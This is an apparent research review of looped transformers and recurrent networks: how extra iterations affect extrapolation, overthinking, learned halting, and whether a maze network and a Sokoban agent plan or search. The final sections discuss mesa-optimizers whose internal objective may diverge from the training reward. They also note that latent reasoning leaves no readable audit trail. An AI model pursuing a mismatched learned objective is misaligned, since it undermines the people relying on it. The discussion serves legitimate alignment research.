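Transformers that repeat their layers behave only partly the same way. They usually improve with more iterations, but large language models of this kind tend to stop improving at about the number of iterations used in training. Smaller models trained on puzzles or chains of facts can keep improving beyond that number, though not in every training run.

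More iterations may help on problems like those in training, on harder problems of the same size, or on larger problems. Evidence that they help in one of these cases is weak evidence that they help in the others. More iterations helped Bansal's maze networks on larger problems, whereas most results on language models concern problems like those in training.

### How a looped language model works

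A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. A looped language model applies the same few layers to the tokens' hidden states several times before each prediction.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped model called Huginn with 3.5 billion parameters. It computes

e = P(x)
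s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}), for i = 1, …, r
p = C(s_r)

Here x is the text, e is its encoded form and p is the probabilities for the next token. The prelude P has two layers, the repeated block R has four and the coda C has two, so running R 32 times gives 2 + 4×32 + 2 = 132 layers.

The design borrows from the convolutional networks. The block receives e at every iteration (recall), and the starting state s₀ is random noise, which encourages path independence. Geiping and colleagues also tried giving the block the current iteration number, but those models could not extrapolate.

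Most current language models get extra computing time by writing out their reasoning (chain of thought). Each written token requires a full pass through the network and lengthens the text that later passes must process. Iterating a block adds no text, which *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) lists as one of the main differences between the two methods. A looped model can also learn from ordinary text, without worked examples of reasoning. But its hidden state stays the same size however long it runs, while written reasoning can grow. Its iterations also leave no text to read, and Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, point out that hidden reasoning lacks the "most accessible audit trail". A looped model can combine the two methods by writing out its reasoning and iterating on every token.

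### What more iterations do for language models

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on about 800 billion tokens. They drew the number of iterations at random, with an average of 32 and occasional much higher values, and computed gradients through only the last eight iterations. The table shows its accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score 25%:

| Iterations | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
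|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 47.1% | 84.8% | 91.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| ARC Challenge (harder science questions) | 24.1% | 23.0% | 32.5% | 34.4% | 38.2% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 29.3% | 36.1% | 45.1% | 48.7% | 65.2% |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model solved none with one iteration and 42% with 32 iterations, under lenient marking of the answers.

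The gain stops at different points on different tasks. Scores on science facts level off by 16 iterations. By one measure, accuracy on the ARC questions stopped improving after 8 to 12 iterations with no worked examples in the prompt, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50. Geiping and colleagues write that HellaSwag nearly peaks at eight iterations, which doesn't match their figures in the table above.

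The extra iterations matter because the model learned to use them. With a single iteration, it barely improved between 180 billion and 800 billion training tokens, so nearly everything it learned in that period depended on repeating the block. In an earlier, failed training run, however, the block learned to ignore its incoming state, and the model predicted text equally well with one iteration or 32.

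It is less clear whether the iterations correspond to steps of reasoning. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) cites one analysis of Huginn's intermediate states that found little evidence of hidden reasoning, and another that could distinguish the sequences of states leading to right answers from those leading to wrong ones. Such a difference could exist without any step-by-step procedure.

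Later models use far fewer iterations. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) presents Ouro, a family of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that run their layers four times. On a wide range of tests, Ouro matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters. The saving is mainly in parameters, because four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take roughly as much computation as one pass through ten billion.

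In *One Model to Loop Them All*, Ladhak, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trained a 52-layer model that lets users run the middle 24 layers one to four times, so four iterations run 124 layers in total. Average accuracy on ten tests was 65.1% with one iteration, about the same as an ordinary model of equal size, and 72.4% with four. The second iteration accounted for 79% of this gain, and the fourth for only 4%. A finished version, Koi-4B, scored 18 with one iteration and 29 with four on an index that combines many benchmarks.

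More iterations can also hurt a model trained to use them. In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a separate 7-billion-parameter programming model for each number of iterations and tested each model with the number it had trained on. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the models with one, two and three iterations scored 43.0%, 64.4% and 27.6% respectively. The design is unusual because each iteration receives the previous state of the preceding token instead of the token's own state, which lets the hardware run iterations in parallel. Yang and colleagues argue that this mismatch does about the same harm at every iteration while the benefit of iterating shrinks. The drop therefore probably doesn't reflect a general limit on looped models. The model from Ladhak's team still improved slightly at three and four iterations.

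### Language models beyond their training range

Four projects from 2026 ran looped language models for more iterations than in training, and none found a large gain:

| Model | Trained with | Result of running longer |
|---|---|---|
| *ARLoop* (2026) | Up to 4 iterations | Predictions of the next token stopped improving after 4 |
| *dLoop* (2026) | Up to 3 extra iterations | GSM8K accuracy was 78.2% with 3, 78.1% with 4 and 78.4% with 5, all below the 79.2% with 2 |
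| *UpLoop* (2026) | Up to 3 iterations | With 4, the average score rose from 58.07 to 58.55, but fell on two of the harder mathematics tests |
| *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) | A fixed number per model | Each model did best at its own number, and the one trained with 9 dropped sharply at 12 |

These models may have learned a block that suits a particular number of iterations. But the tests are also a poor check of extrapolation, because ordinary benchmarks aren't sorted by how much computation each question requires. Bansal's team knew that larger mazes needed more iterations, whereas nobody knows whether a typical mathematics question needs a fifth iteration.

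### Two small puzzle solvers

Puzzles provide a clearer test. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with 27 million parameters, has two transformer modules that each keep their own hidden state. The low-level module updates its state several times, then the high-level module updates its state once. A step consists of a few rounds of these updates, after which the network reads an answer from the high-level state. The network runs for up to 16 steps. Training applies a loss after every step but backpropagates through only the last update of each state.

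Sudoku-Extreme is a collection of very hard Sudoku puzzles. After training on 1,000 of them and many altered copies, the network solved 55.0% of the test puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model reached 87.4% with only 5 million parameters. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) explain in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* that this model replaces the two modules with a single network of two layers. For Sudoku, the single network updates a working state six times, then uses that state to update an answer state once, and does this three times per step. A step therefore has 21 iterations, and 16 steps have 336.

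Looping matters more than having two levels. Rodrigues and Kang compared the Hierarchical Reasoning Model with other networks over 16 steps on Sudoku. The number of wrong cells fell steadily in that model and in two plain looped transformers, but stayed above 30 out of 81 in networks that did not repeatedly refine the grid. One of the plain looped transformers solved slightly more puzzles than the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Merging the Tiny Recursive Model's two states had lowered its accuracy from 87.4% to 71.9%, but Glass and colleagues then built a one-state version in which some parts change more slowly than others, and it beat the original design by 3.8 points.

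The number of useful steps depends on the puzzle. When Rodrigues and Kang froze the high-level state early in a Sudoku run, the share of correct cells fell by 9 percentage points, but freezing it after step eight did little harm. On mazes, the answer had largely settled after the first step. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, found the same contrast in both puzzle solvers. When they disturbed the state at a single maze cell, 58% of the resulting change in the Tiny Recursive Model's answer state stayed at that cell or next to it on the route, compared with 2.6% expected by chance. Individual updates are thus mostly local, and repetition combines them into a full solution.

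### Spoiling an easy Sudoku

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* tests the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on puzzles far easier than those in training, with only one row or one cell left blank. The network often found the answer within a few steps and then changed it to a wrong one. It kept a stable solution on only about 75% of these puzzles. Sometimes it never found the answer, even with one missing cell, because nothing in the design prevents it from overwriting the given digits. But on the very hard test puzzles, it kept its solutions once it had found them.

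The researchers attribute this to training. The network saw only very hard puzzles, and each step learned separately to produce the full solution, so it had little practice with nearly finished grids. They added a copy of each training puzzle with some blanks filled in, a remedy that resembles progressive loss. This removed the failures on easy puzzles and raised accuracy on hard ones from 55.0% to 59.9%.

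For individual hard puzzles, the error usually stayed flat for many steps and then dropped to zero almost at once. This is compatible with the steady progress that Rodrigues and Kang found, because they averaged over many puzzles, and sudden drops at different times produce a smooth average. The researchers conclude that the network guesses until it lands near a solution. When they gave it many attempts at each puzzle, using randomness in the input and in training, accuracy rose to 96.9%. But a sudden drop doesn't prove guessing, because one correct deduction in a hard Sudoku can settle most of the remaining cells. A systematic solver might therefore also show no visible progress until the end.

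### Harder problems of the same size

The Tiny Recursive Model can keep solving puzzles long after the number of steps it trained with. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, took 1,000 of the hardest puzzles from the Sudoku-Extreme test set and ran trained versions of the model for 512 steps instead of 16, with the same parameters:

| Version | Solved by step 16 | Solved by step 512 |
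|---|---|---|
| With attention | 59.2% | 87.5% |
| Without attention | 74.4% | 91.9% |
| A second version with attention | 52.1% | 72.6% |

The first version had 408 unsolved puzzles at step 16 and solved 283 of them later, half of these by step 62. Overthinking was rare. Of the 875 puzzles it solved at some point, it never lost the answers to 859, and it had recovered the answers to the other 16 by step 512.

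Krishna and colleagues describe the late successes as unfinished computations, but their measurements also fit repeated guessing. Before a late success, the hidden state changed by about the same amount at each step. At the step that solved the puzzle, the answer state made its largest change so far in 99.3% of cases, and then the changes became much smaller. This pattern doesn't show the network getting gradually closer to the answer. The puzzles it never solved were also rated no harder than the ones it solved. Under either explanation, extra steps are useful in Sudoku because a simple program can check whether a completed grid is valid and stop the run.

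These puzzles come from the same collection as the training puzzles and also have 81 cells, so the result shows that extra steps help on hard problems of that size, but not that the network can handle larger grids.

*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* explains mathematically how extra iterations first help and then hurt on harder problems. The task is to decide which of 32 points are connected. In the main example, the researchers trained a one-layer looped transformer with three iterations on eight separate paths of four points. With six iterations, it correctly identified which points were connected in two paths of 16 points. It missed some connections with fewer iterations and predicted false ones with too many.

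After training, the hidden state after t iterations is

H_t = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) · (P^(3^t) − E)

P is a 32×32 table that spreads a little weight from each point to its neighbours, and P^m repeats this m times. Each iteration cubes the table, so three iterations spread the weight 27 times and six spread it 729 times. 27 spreads carry too little weight from one end of a 16-point path to the other. E is a table with the same number in every entry, which treats all points as equally connected.

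The learned number γ determines how much of the real structure remains. If γ were exactly 1, extra iterations would do no harm. But when the weight hasn't spread completely by the last training iteration, mixing in a little of E reduces the error, so training makes γ slightly smaller than 1. If γ is 0.999, the factor multiplying the real structure is 99% after three iterations, 69% after six and 4% after eight. By then, the table is almost equal to E, and the network predicts connections between separate paths.

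Training with more iterations leaves less error to correct, which brings γ closer to 1 and widens the range of safe iteration counts. The proof applies to a very simplified transformer, without feed-forward layers or the usual normalization of attention scores. But it shows that overthinking can come from a small compromise that lowers the training loss but grows when the network runs longer.

### Longer chains of facts

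In some experiments, harder problems also have longer inputs. Kohli and colleagues studied questions such as who is married to the performer of the song "Imagine". Answering takes two lookups, or hops, first from the song to John Lennon and then from him to Yoko Ono. Their networks had to give the final answer directly, without writing down the intermediate one.

An ordinary transformer may store the fact about Lennon's marriage only in its early layers. By the time it has worked out that the performer is Lennon, it has already passed those layers. A looped transformer runs through the same layers again, so every fact is available at each iteration. Kohli and colleagues tested this with invented facts, 5% of which never appeared in any two-hop training question. Looped networks with two or more iterations learned to combine those facts, but ordinary transformers never did, even with as many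 total layers as a looped network.

The task with longer chains uses 200 invented entities and ten relations, each of which links every entity to exactly one entity. The input is a starting entity and a list of relations, and the output is the entity at the end of the chain. The network has to memorize all 2,000 single facts because none appear in the input. Each additional hop adds one token to the input and one lookup to the computation.

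The repeated block had four layers. Some networks trained with a fixed number of iterations, from one to eight, and others with a number that varied randomly between two and eight. Training began with short chains and added a hop whenever accuracy reached 95%. A network trained with six iterations learned chains of up to 13 hops, and one trained with eight learned up to 16, which is about two hops per iteration.

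When the networks ran for the same number of iterations as in training, they all failed on chains longer than those they had learned. When they ran for more iterations, the network trained with six reached 17 hops and the one trained with eight reached 24. Only networks trained with more than four iterations extrapolated this way. Ordinary transformers with up to 24 layers did not extrapolate at all.

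The limit of four may not be a precise threshold, because networks with fewer iterations also learned shorter chains. To separate the two effects, Kohli and colleagues trained several networks on the same chains of up to 12 hops:

| Iterations in training | Longest chains solved with extra iterations |
|---|---|
| 6 | 14 hops |
| 8 | 19 hops |
| Varying, 2 to 8 | 19 hops |

Training with more iterations therefore helped networks extrapolate even when the training data was identical. Varying the number of iterations during training did not extend the range beyond that of the network trained with eight. The main advantage of varying it was that the network learned longer chains, of about 20 hops, when training was allowed to continue. It also made the network lose correct answers more slowly when run for too many iterations.

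All of these networks stopped benefiting from more iterations at some point, which was about 15 iterations for the network with varying iterations. Kohli and colleagues measured how far the correct entity's score was above that of the highest-scoring wrong entity. This margin grew with each iteration up to a peak, then shrank, and the peak was lower for longer chains. Feeding the input back in at every iteration didn't prevent the decline. They also tried Geiping's rule for stopping early, which ends a run when the predictions barely change between iterations. It often stopped too soon, so they added the condition that the network must also be confident.

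An earlier version of the experiment gave a much more impressive but misleading result, in which networks trained on chains of up to 40 hops seemed to solve chains of 80. Kohli and colleagues then replaced parts of the hidden state during a run and found that only the last few relations affected the answer. In the earlier data, the same relation could lead from several entities to a single one, so chains with different starting points tended to merge, and the final relations nearly determined the answer. Making each relation lead from different entities to different entities removed this shortcut.

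Even without a shortcut, the outcome can depend on chance. Kohli and colleagues trained the five-iteration network five times using a standard parameter initialization. One copy gained nothing from extra iterations, one improved without overthinking, and the other three improved to varying degrees and then got worse. Results were more consistent when each block was initialized to pass its input through unchanged.

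*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found the same inconsistency in binary addition. The best looped networks stayed accurate on numbers much longer than those in training, while others failed soon after the training length. The standard deviation of accuracy on longer numbers was 0.087 or 0.122 for looped networks, depending on how the researchers set the number of iterations. It was below 0.01 for ordinary transformers, which did poorly in every run. These scores use the best iteration for each length, so a better rule for when to stop would not have improved the failed runs.

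## When does training favour an iterated procedure over a direct answer?

In theory, training favours an iterated procedure when the problems vary a lot, the network is small for its task and extra computing time carries little penalty. The experiments only partly confirm this. One penalty on slow answers badly damaged extrapolation, but several networks penalised for computing time still learned to solve harder problems. The Sokoban agent learned to delay its moves, although every step reduced its reward.

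### The theoretical argument

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues argue that solving a problem well takes a certain amount of optimization. They measure it in bits, each of which halves the number of candidate solutions. This optimization can happen during training, by tuning the network, or when the network is used. The paper is about learned search, but the same reasoning applies to simpler procedures such as dead-end filling.

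Tuning has to cover every kind of problem, whereas work at the time of use goes entirely into the problem at hand. The paper models this trade-off as

x* = argmax_x [(P − f(x))/N + x]

Here P is the total optimization that training can supply, N is the number of kinds of problem, and x is the optimization that the network performs on each problem. Building a network that can do this costs training f(x), which leaves (P − f(x))/N for tuning on each kind. As an illustration, suppose P = 10,000 and f(x) = x²:

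| Kinds of problem (N) | Best x | Total per problem | Total if x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

With two kinds of problem, the network's own work adds almost nothing. With 1,000, training should spend its whole budget on building the procedure.

The formula has no term for running time, but we can add one by subtracting a penalty of c for each bit of x. If c is 0.5, the best x for 100 kinds of problem falls from 50 to 25, while for 1,000 kinds it stays at 100. If c is 1, the best x is 0 in every row. Enough variety can outweigh a moderate penalty on running time, but not a large one.

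Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that each kind of problem needs a completely different policy, whereas tuning a network on one maze also helps with others. Many training mazes may therefore count as only a few kinds. More variety also didn't always help in practice, since networks trained on mazes with loops became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes.

A penalty on running time should favour heuristics learned during training. The speed prior formalises a similar preference for quick computation. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes it as a probability distribution that gives little weight to strings that no program can compute efficiently. Memory has the opposite effect, because a recurrent network can store partial results and finish the computation later, so a limit on the time per output matters less.

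### Does a small network help?

Hubinger and colleagues also expect limited size to favour general procedures, because a small network cannot store many special cases. Weight tying is one way to limit size. The recurrent networks of 2021 extrapolated better than feed-forward ones, but the two kinds of network differed in number of parameters as well as in weight tying.

*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* separates the effect of reusing blocks from that of having fewer parameters. It compares transformers that repeat one block 12 times with others of the same total depth that cycle through two to 12 different blocks. On the task with 24 rearrangements, the networks that repeat one block got 21% of items right at length 64. Networks with 12 different blocks got 15% when narrowed to match the parameter count, and 26% at full width. Among networks with matched parameter counts, those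 with two to six blocks did best, at 25% to 28%. With only three networks per setting and such low scores, this is weak evidence either way, but it doesn't suggest that fewer parameters reliably lead to a better procedure.

A network's architecture can matter more than its size, because some architectures make a direct answer impossible. Narrow convolutional filters rule out a quick answer to a long prefix sum, whereas a transformer has no such limit. The successful looped transformers in the same paper still learned to work along the string one bit per iteration. Trained on 32 bits, they were nearly perfect at 128 but failed before 256, whereas the convolutional networks reached 512. The paper attributes the difference to the narrow filters, which force step-by-step processing and keep distant bits from affecting each step.

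### Penalizing slow answers

Bansal and colleagues tried a penalty on running time at a reviewer's suggestion. They weighted the loss by coefficients that increase with the iteration number, so that a wrong answer costs more the later it occurs. The table compares the results with those of their other networks with recall:

| Training loss | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by iteration | 72.45% | 0% |
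| Final iteration only | 96.19% | 82.72% |
| Progressive loss | 97.12% | 97.30% |

The penalized networks reached over 99% accuracy on the training mazes. A plausible explanation for the drop is that the penalty rewarded tricks that are quick on small mazes but fail over longer distances. Most side passages in a 9×9 maze are short, so a block could learn to recognize whole passages instead of following them step by step.

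Even with the penalty, the networks did more than store answers. They still solved 93.8% of 33×33 mazes, which have 13 times the area of the training mazes. A 512-bit string needs more than three times the 30 iterations used in training, so the networks that solved these strings must have continued a procedure well beyond that point. But the penalized networks could no longer continue it reliably over very long distances.

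Bansal and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. The average on strings has a margin of error of almost nine points. They also don't report how accuracy changed as the networks ran, so the networks could have failed because of overthinking or because they never learned a step that works at that size.

### Networks that learn when to stop

Graves's halting unit, from 2016, made computing time part of what a network learns. Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, changed the method so that the network treats stopping as a matter of chance. At step n, the network outputs λ_n, the probability of stopping now if it hasn't stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at step n is

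p_n = λ_n · (1 − λ_1) · … · (1 − λ_{n−1})

If λ is 0.2, 0.5 and 1 at the first three steps, the network stops after one step with probability 0.2, and after two or three steps with probability 0.4 each. The training loss is

L = Σ p_n · L_n + β · KL(p ‖ prior)

L_n is the loss of the answer at step n, and KL measures how far the stopping probabilities are from a prior distribution chosen in advance. The prior is geometric, so each step, if reached, has the same chance of being the last. Its average number of steps is adjustable.

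Banino and colleagues trained a network on a parity task with 96 numbers, using inputs with 1 to 48 non-zero entries, and tested it on inputs with 49 to 96. Their network was almost perfect on the harder inputs, while one using Graves's method did no better than guessing. Their network took about five steps on the harder inputs, nearly twice as many as on inputs like those in training.

PonderNet only partly penalises time, because its KL term can also push a network to take more steps. With a prior of ten steps, the network settled at about three, so the KL term did not make it quick. The only setting that failed was a prior of about one step, which is in effect a strong time penalty.

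Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels*, used Graves's method with its explicit cost on steps. Their convolutional networks receive the encoded image at every step. One task was mazes, and the other was PathFinder, in which an image shows two long dashed curves among shorter ones and the network decides whether two dots mark the ends of the same curve. They trained on a mixture of curves with 9, 14 and 18 dashes, and on a mixture of 9×9 and 15×15 mazes. These are the results on harder problems:

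| Network | 21 dashes | 24 dashes | 19×19 mazes | 25×25 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocRNN, learned halting | 92.9% | 85.8% | 86.8% | 50.0% |
| ConvGRU, learned halting | 82.6% | 74.1% | 75.1% | 46.9% |
| hConvGRU, fixed number of steps | 64.2% | 58.4% | 16.2% | 5.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

LocRNN is modelled on the visual cortex, and the other two are gated convolutional networks. The networks with learned halting ran for more steps on longer curves and on mazes with longer routes. On PathFinder, they typically stopped after four to six steps on the shortest curves and took up to nine on the longest.

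These results show that networks trained with a penalty on time can extrapolate, but not that the penalty helps. The rows differ in architecture as well as in halting, and the hConvGRU trained successfully on PathFinder in only one of three attempts. Also, nine steps is still fewer than the 12 iterations the PathFinder networks could use in training. A network with plain weight tying, similar to the one from 2021, learned neither task even with the halting unit.

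### Why the costs have different effects

The results appear to conflict partly because the tests differed in difficulty. Veerabadran and colleagues trained networks on mazes with sides of up to 15, and these solved half of the 25×25 mazes. Bansal's penalized networks, trained on 9×9 mazes, solved nearly all 33×33 mazes and failed only at 59×59. Both results fit the view that networks trained with a time penalty can extrapolate moderately, but nobody has tested the halting networks on jumps in size as large as the ones where Bansal's failed.

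The two methods also penalise different things. PonderNet doesn't penalise an unfinished answer at step three if the network has no chance of stopping there, so the network can take ten steps on a hard problem and be penalised only for the extra time. Bansal's weighted loss is used without a halting unit, so a network can't avoid the penalty for an unfinished answer by waiting when a problem needs more work.

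A third difference is the mixture of problems. Veerabadran and colleagues deliberately mixed difficulty levels so that networks would not learn to use the same number of steps for every problem. *RecurTrace* (2026) adds the time penalties from Graves and PonderNet to a looped language model whose other parameters stay fixed. In all six settings, the model learned to stop after one iteration, because the penalty applied to every example and extra iterations helped only a few. The paper notes that this is not evidence against either method when it trains the whole network.

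*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) trained looped transformers with different amounts of emphasis on early answers. A moderate emphasis let the networks stop early on easy inputs, but too much could damage the computation.

*Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) explains that if nothing in training favours stopping early, a language model's stopping unit puts all its weight on the last iteration, where predictions are best. Ouro's training therefore pulls the stopping probabilities towards being equal at every iteration. According to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, this is meant to make stopping depend on the difficulty of the input rather than on a general preference for less computing. Most tokens still stopped after two or three of the four iterations, and neighbouring tokens usually stopped at about the same point.

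Learned halting may have benefits beyond saving computation. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* trained networks to choose their stopping point with a reward for accuracy and no penalty for running longer. On binary addition with numbers of 20 to 60 digits, after training on fewer than 20, these networks got 39.2% right using their own stopping rule, compared with 29.6% for networks whose stopping point varied randomly around the input length. The paper explains that training at several stopping points teaches a network to keep its answer stable between them. Stable answers don't guarantee a good procedure, however. On a copying task, the learned rule gave very consistent results but only 41.3% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for random variation.

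To isolate the effect of penalising each step, an experimenter would have to train one architecture on the same mixture of problems and change only the size of the penalty. They may also need to control the number of training iterations, because the looped transformers that learned chains of facts extrapolated only if they had trained with more than four. A high penalty could therefore hurt extrapolation simply by leaving the network too few iterations to learn from.

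### When the Sokoban agent starts to benefit from time

The Sokoban agent has no halting unit, but its rewards penalise every move. Over two billion steps of training, Taufeeque and colleagues tracked how much the agent gained from eight forced thinking steps. Most of the gain appeared within the first 70 million steps, less than 4% of training. It grew a little more until about 200 million steps, then stayed roughly constant on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones.

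They suggest that the agent got better at deciding for itself when to think on medium levels, so forced thinking helped less. A simpler explanation is that it had fewer failures left to fix, since the share of medium levels it failed fell from 52% to 23% between 100 million and two billion steps.

The timing agrees with that of the separate agent that Bush and colleagues trained. That agent began to benefit from extra thinking steps early in training, at about the point when it began to form plans and could use the steps to improve them. Many skills improve together early in training, so this correlation is weak evidence of a causal link. Both measurements show when an agent became able to use extra time, and pacing may have started later.

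### Does waiting pay in Sokoban?

A rough calculation shows whether the rewards favour delay. Six forced thinking steps raised the solve rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points. Suppose that:

- six steps of pacing help as much as six forced thinking steps and cost 0.1 each
- a solved level takes 30 steps, the median solution length in the training set
- a failed level runs to the 120-step limit
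- the agent earns the same for placing boxes whether or not it finishes

A failed level then costs 12 points in step penalties, compared with 3 for a solved one. The table gives the average effect per level, first in plain points and then with the 3% discount per step that training applies:

| | Plain points | Discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of six steps | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Gain from the finishing bonus (4.7% of 10) | 0.47 | 0.19 |
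| Gain from avoided step penalties (4.7% of 9) | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Total gain | 0.89 | 0.25 |

In raw points, the finishing bonus alone doesn't make up for the delay, but the bonus and the avoided penalties together do. By this estimate, each extra solved level is worth about 19 points. The training record gives almost the same figure. As the agent's solve rate on medium levels rose from 47.9% to 76.6%, its average score rose from −0.98 to 4.52, or about 19 points per extra solved level, though faster solutions may account for part of the increase in score.

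The discounted column, which is closer to what training optimizes, supports the opposite conclusion. Discounting removes most of the value of the finishing bonus because it is far in the future, while the loss from the delay is immediate. A six-step delay also postpones every later reward, reducing its value by another 17%. Waiting six steps at the start of every medium level would therefore lower the discounted score.

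Waiting on every level would make even less sense in training, which uses easier levels. By the end of training, the agent failed only 0.7% of new levels of that kind. Even if waiting fixed all of these failures, it would gain only 0.13 plain points per level and lose 0.60. At 100 million steps the agent still failed 4.6%, so waiting could have gained 0.87, but only if it fixed every failure.

Delay can increase the agent's expected return if it delays only on levels where a mistake is likely. A four-step loop lowers the undiscounted return by 0.4 points, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of solving the level by about two percentage points. With discounting, the threshold is roughly seven percentage points, and higher still once we count the postponement of other rewards. This fits the agent's behaviour, because it paces on only some levels and tends to do so when its plan is poor.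 Discounting may also help explain why the agent retrained with a smaller NOOP penalty didn't wait longer overall, since a NOOP postpones later rewards as much as any other step.

Reinforcement learning can also teach an agent directly how long to compute. *Learning When to Think* (2026) gives agents a stopping unit and trains it on the reward that follows. On six of seven tasks, they scored as well as or better than agents with other learned stopping methods, and they used fewer computing steps on all seven. On one task, a random rule that took a single step did best, so agents had no reason to learn to compute for longer.

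## Are these procedures search, and are the networks mesa-optimizers?

The maze network doesn't search under any of the main definitions. The Sokoban agent plans, and it searches in a limited way by building competing routes for a box and keeping one. It is much less clear that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, which would have to score its plans against an internal objective. One paper claims that the agent does this, but the numbers that the paper identifies as the objective partly reflect how far the network has got in building each route.

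### Four definitions

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. If training produces such a system, the system is a mesa-optimizer and its objective is the mesa-objective. The definition depends on the computation inside the system, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for a design that would, but the cap itself does no searching, so it isn't an optimizer.

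The mesa-objective matters because it may match the training reward only on the training data. In the paper's example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. If the agent has learned to look for red things, it will ignore blue doors in a new maze and head for any red object.

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually say that an agent plans if it uses an explicit model of the world to choose the actions with the best consequences. A model-free agent has no such model, so Bush and colleagues use a looser definition, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. Bush and colleagues don't specify how the agent must predict consequences or how many plans it must compare.

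Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) distinguish having a plan from searching for one. A network causally represents a plan if a probe can read future actions from its hidden state and editing that state changes the actions to match. To search, a network must also generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes, even if only roughly, and select the one with the highest value.

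Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, list four parts of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a transition model that gives the states each action leads to, a heuristic for deciding what to explore next, and a value function for choosing the final plan. *Interpreting learned search* presents the same analysis of the Sokoban network as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

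The definitions give different verdicts on the agent but agree on the maze network:

| Definition | Maze network | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (Bush and colleagues) | No | Yes |
| Search among several plans (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024) | No | No in the 2024 paper, but later evidence supports a limited yes |
| Four parts of a search algorithm (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025) | No | Yes, with differences from textbook search |
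| Optimizer with an explicit objective (Hubinger and colleagues) | No | Yes in the 2025 paper, but doubtful |

### The maze network

The maze network closely resembles dead-end filling, which never compares routes. Only mazes with loops have two complete routes to choose between, and in those mazes the network keeps both sides of the loop. A procedure that selected the best route would have to drop one side.

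Each round removes paths that lead nowhere, so the procedure could be described as search by elimination. But it never scores the remaining paths, so it doesn't meet the definitions that require choosing the best candidate.

The network connects whatever two ends it receives in almost any loop-free maze, but this behaviour doesn't show that it is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call what a system appears to optimize its behavioural objective, and they point out that even a bottle cap has one, even if only to behave like a bottle cap. The two ends are part of the network's input, like the numbers given to a sorting program, and no known part of its computation measures how good a route is.

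The network also doesn't meet the definition of planning. It takes no actions, and even if we count its route as a plan, the network doesn't predict what would happen to someone who followed it.

### The Sokoban agent's plans

Probes and edits show that the agent forms plans that influence its moves. Its hidden state is more like a set of signposts, such as "push a box on this square down", than a list of moves. Bush and colleagues trained probes with 10,240 parameters, given a layer's whole hidden state, to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These did only somewhat better than probes given only the board. To get a sequence of actions, we have to follow the signposts from square to square. The 2024 definition of a plan allows for this, because it lets the probe use the future position of the board when it predicts the action there.

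There is less evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. Bush's team mainly shows selected examples in which it drops a blocked route or sends a box to a different target. Their experiments on levels with a blocked-corridor trap are more informative. When they edited layer 2 to represent that the player would step into the corridor, the agent usually stopped making the push that would block it, even though they hadn't edited the box's planned direction. Editing that direction worked no better than a random edit in layer 2, but much better in layer 3. The researchers suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, then updates the boxes' routes in layer 3.

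Bush's team concludes that the agent's procedure resembles parallel bidirectional search, which works from both ends and takes about half as many rounds as working from one. They call this part of their analysis qualitative because it rests on the shape of the plans over time.

### Why the 2024 paper found no search

Taufeeque and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2024, with low confidence. They found no readable value for each plan, no link between thinking time and the amount of work a textbook search would need, and no sign that the network held several plans at once.

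To look for plan values, they trained probes to predict the network's estimate of future reward. A probe on the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in this estimate, depending on the layer. Probes on single squares explained 41.0% to 79.2%, and plots of their predictions showed no separate values for different plans. The researchers think the whole-board probe mostly counts the squares the player will step on. This is plausible because an agent certain to finish a level in n steps expects 14 − 0.1n points before discounting, so n determines the estimate. But the test could easily miss values for individual routes, since the probes predicted a number for the whole level.

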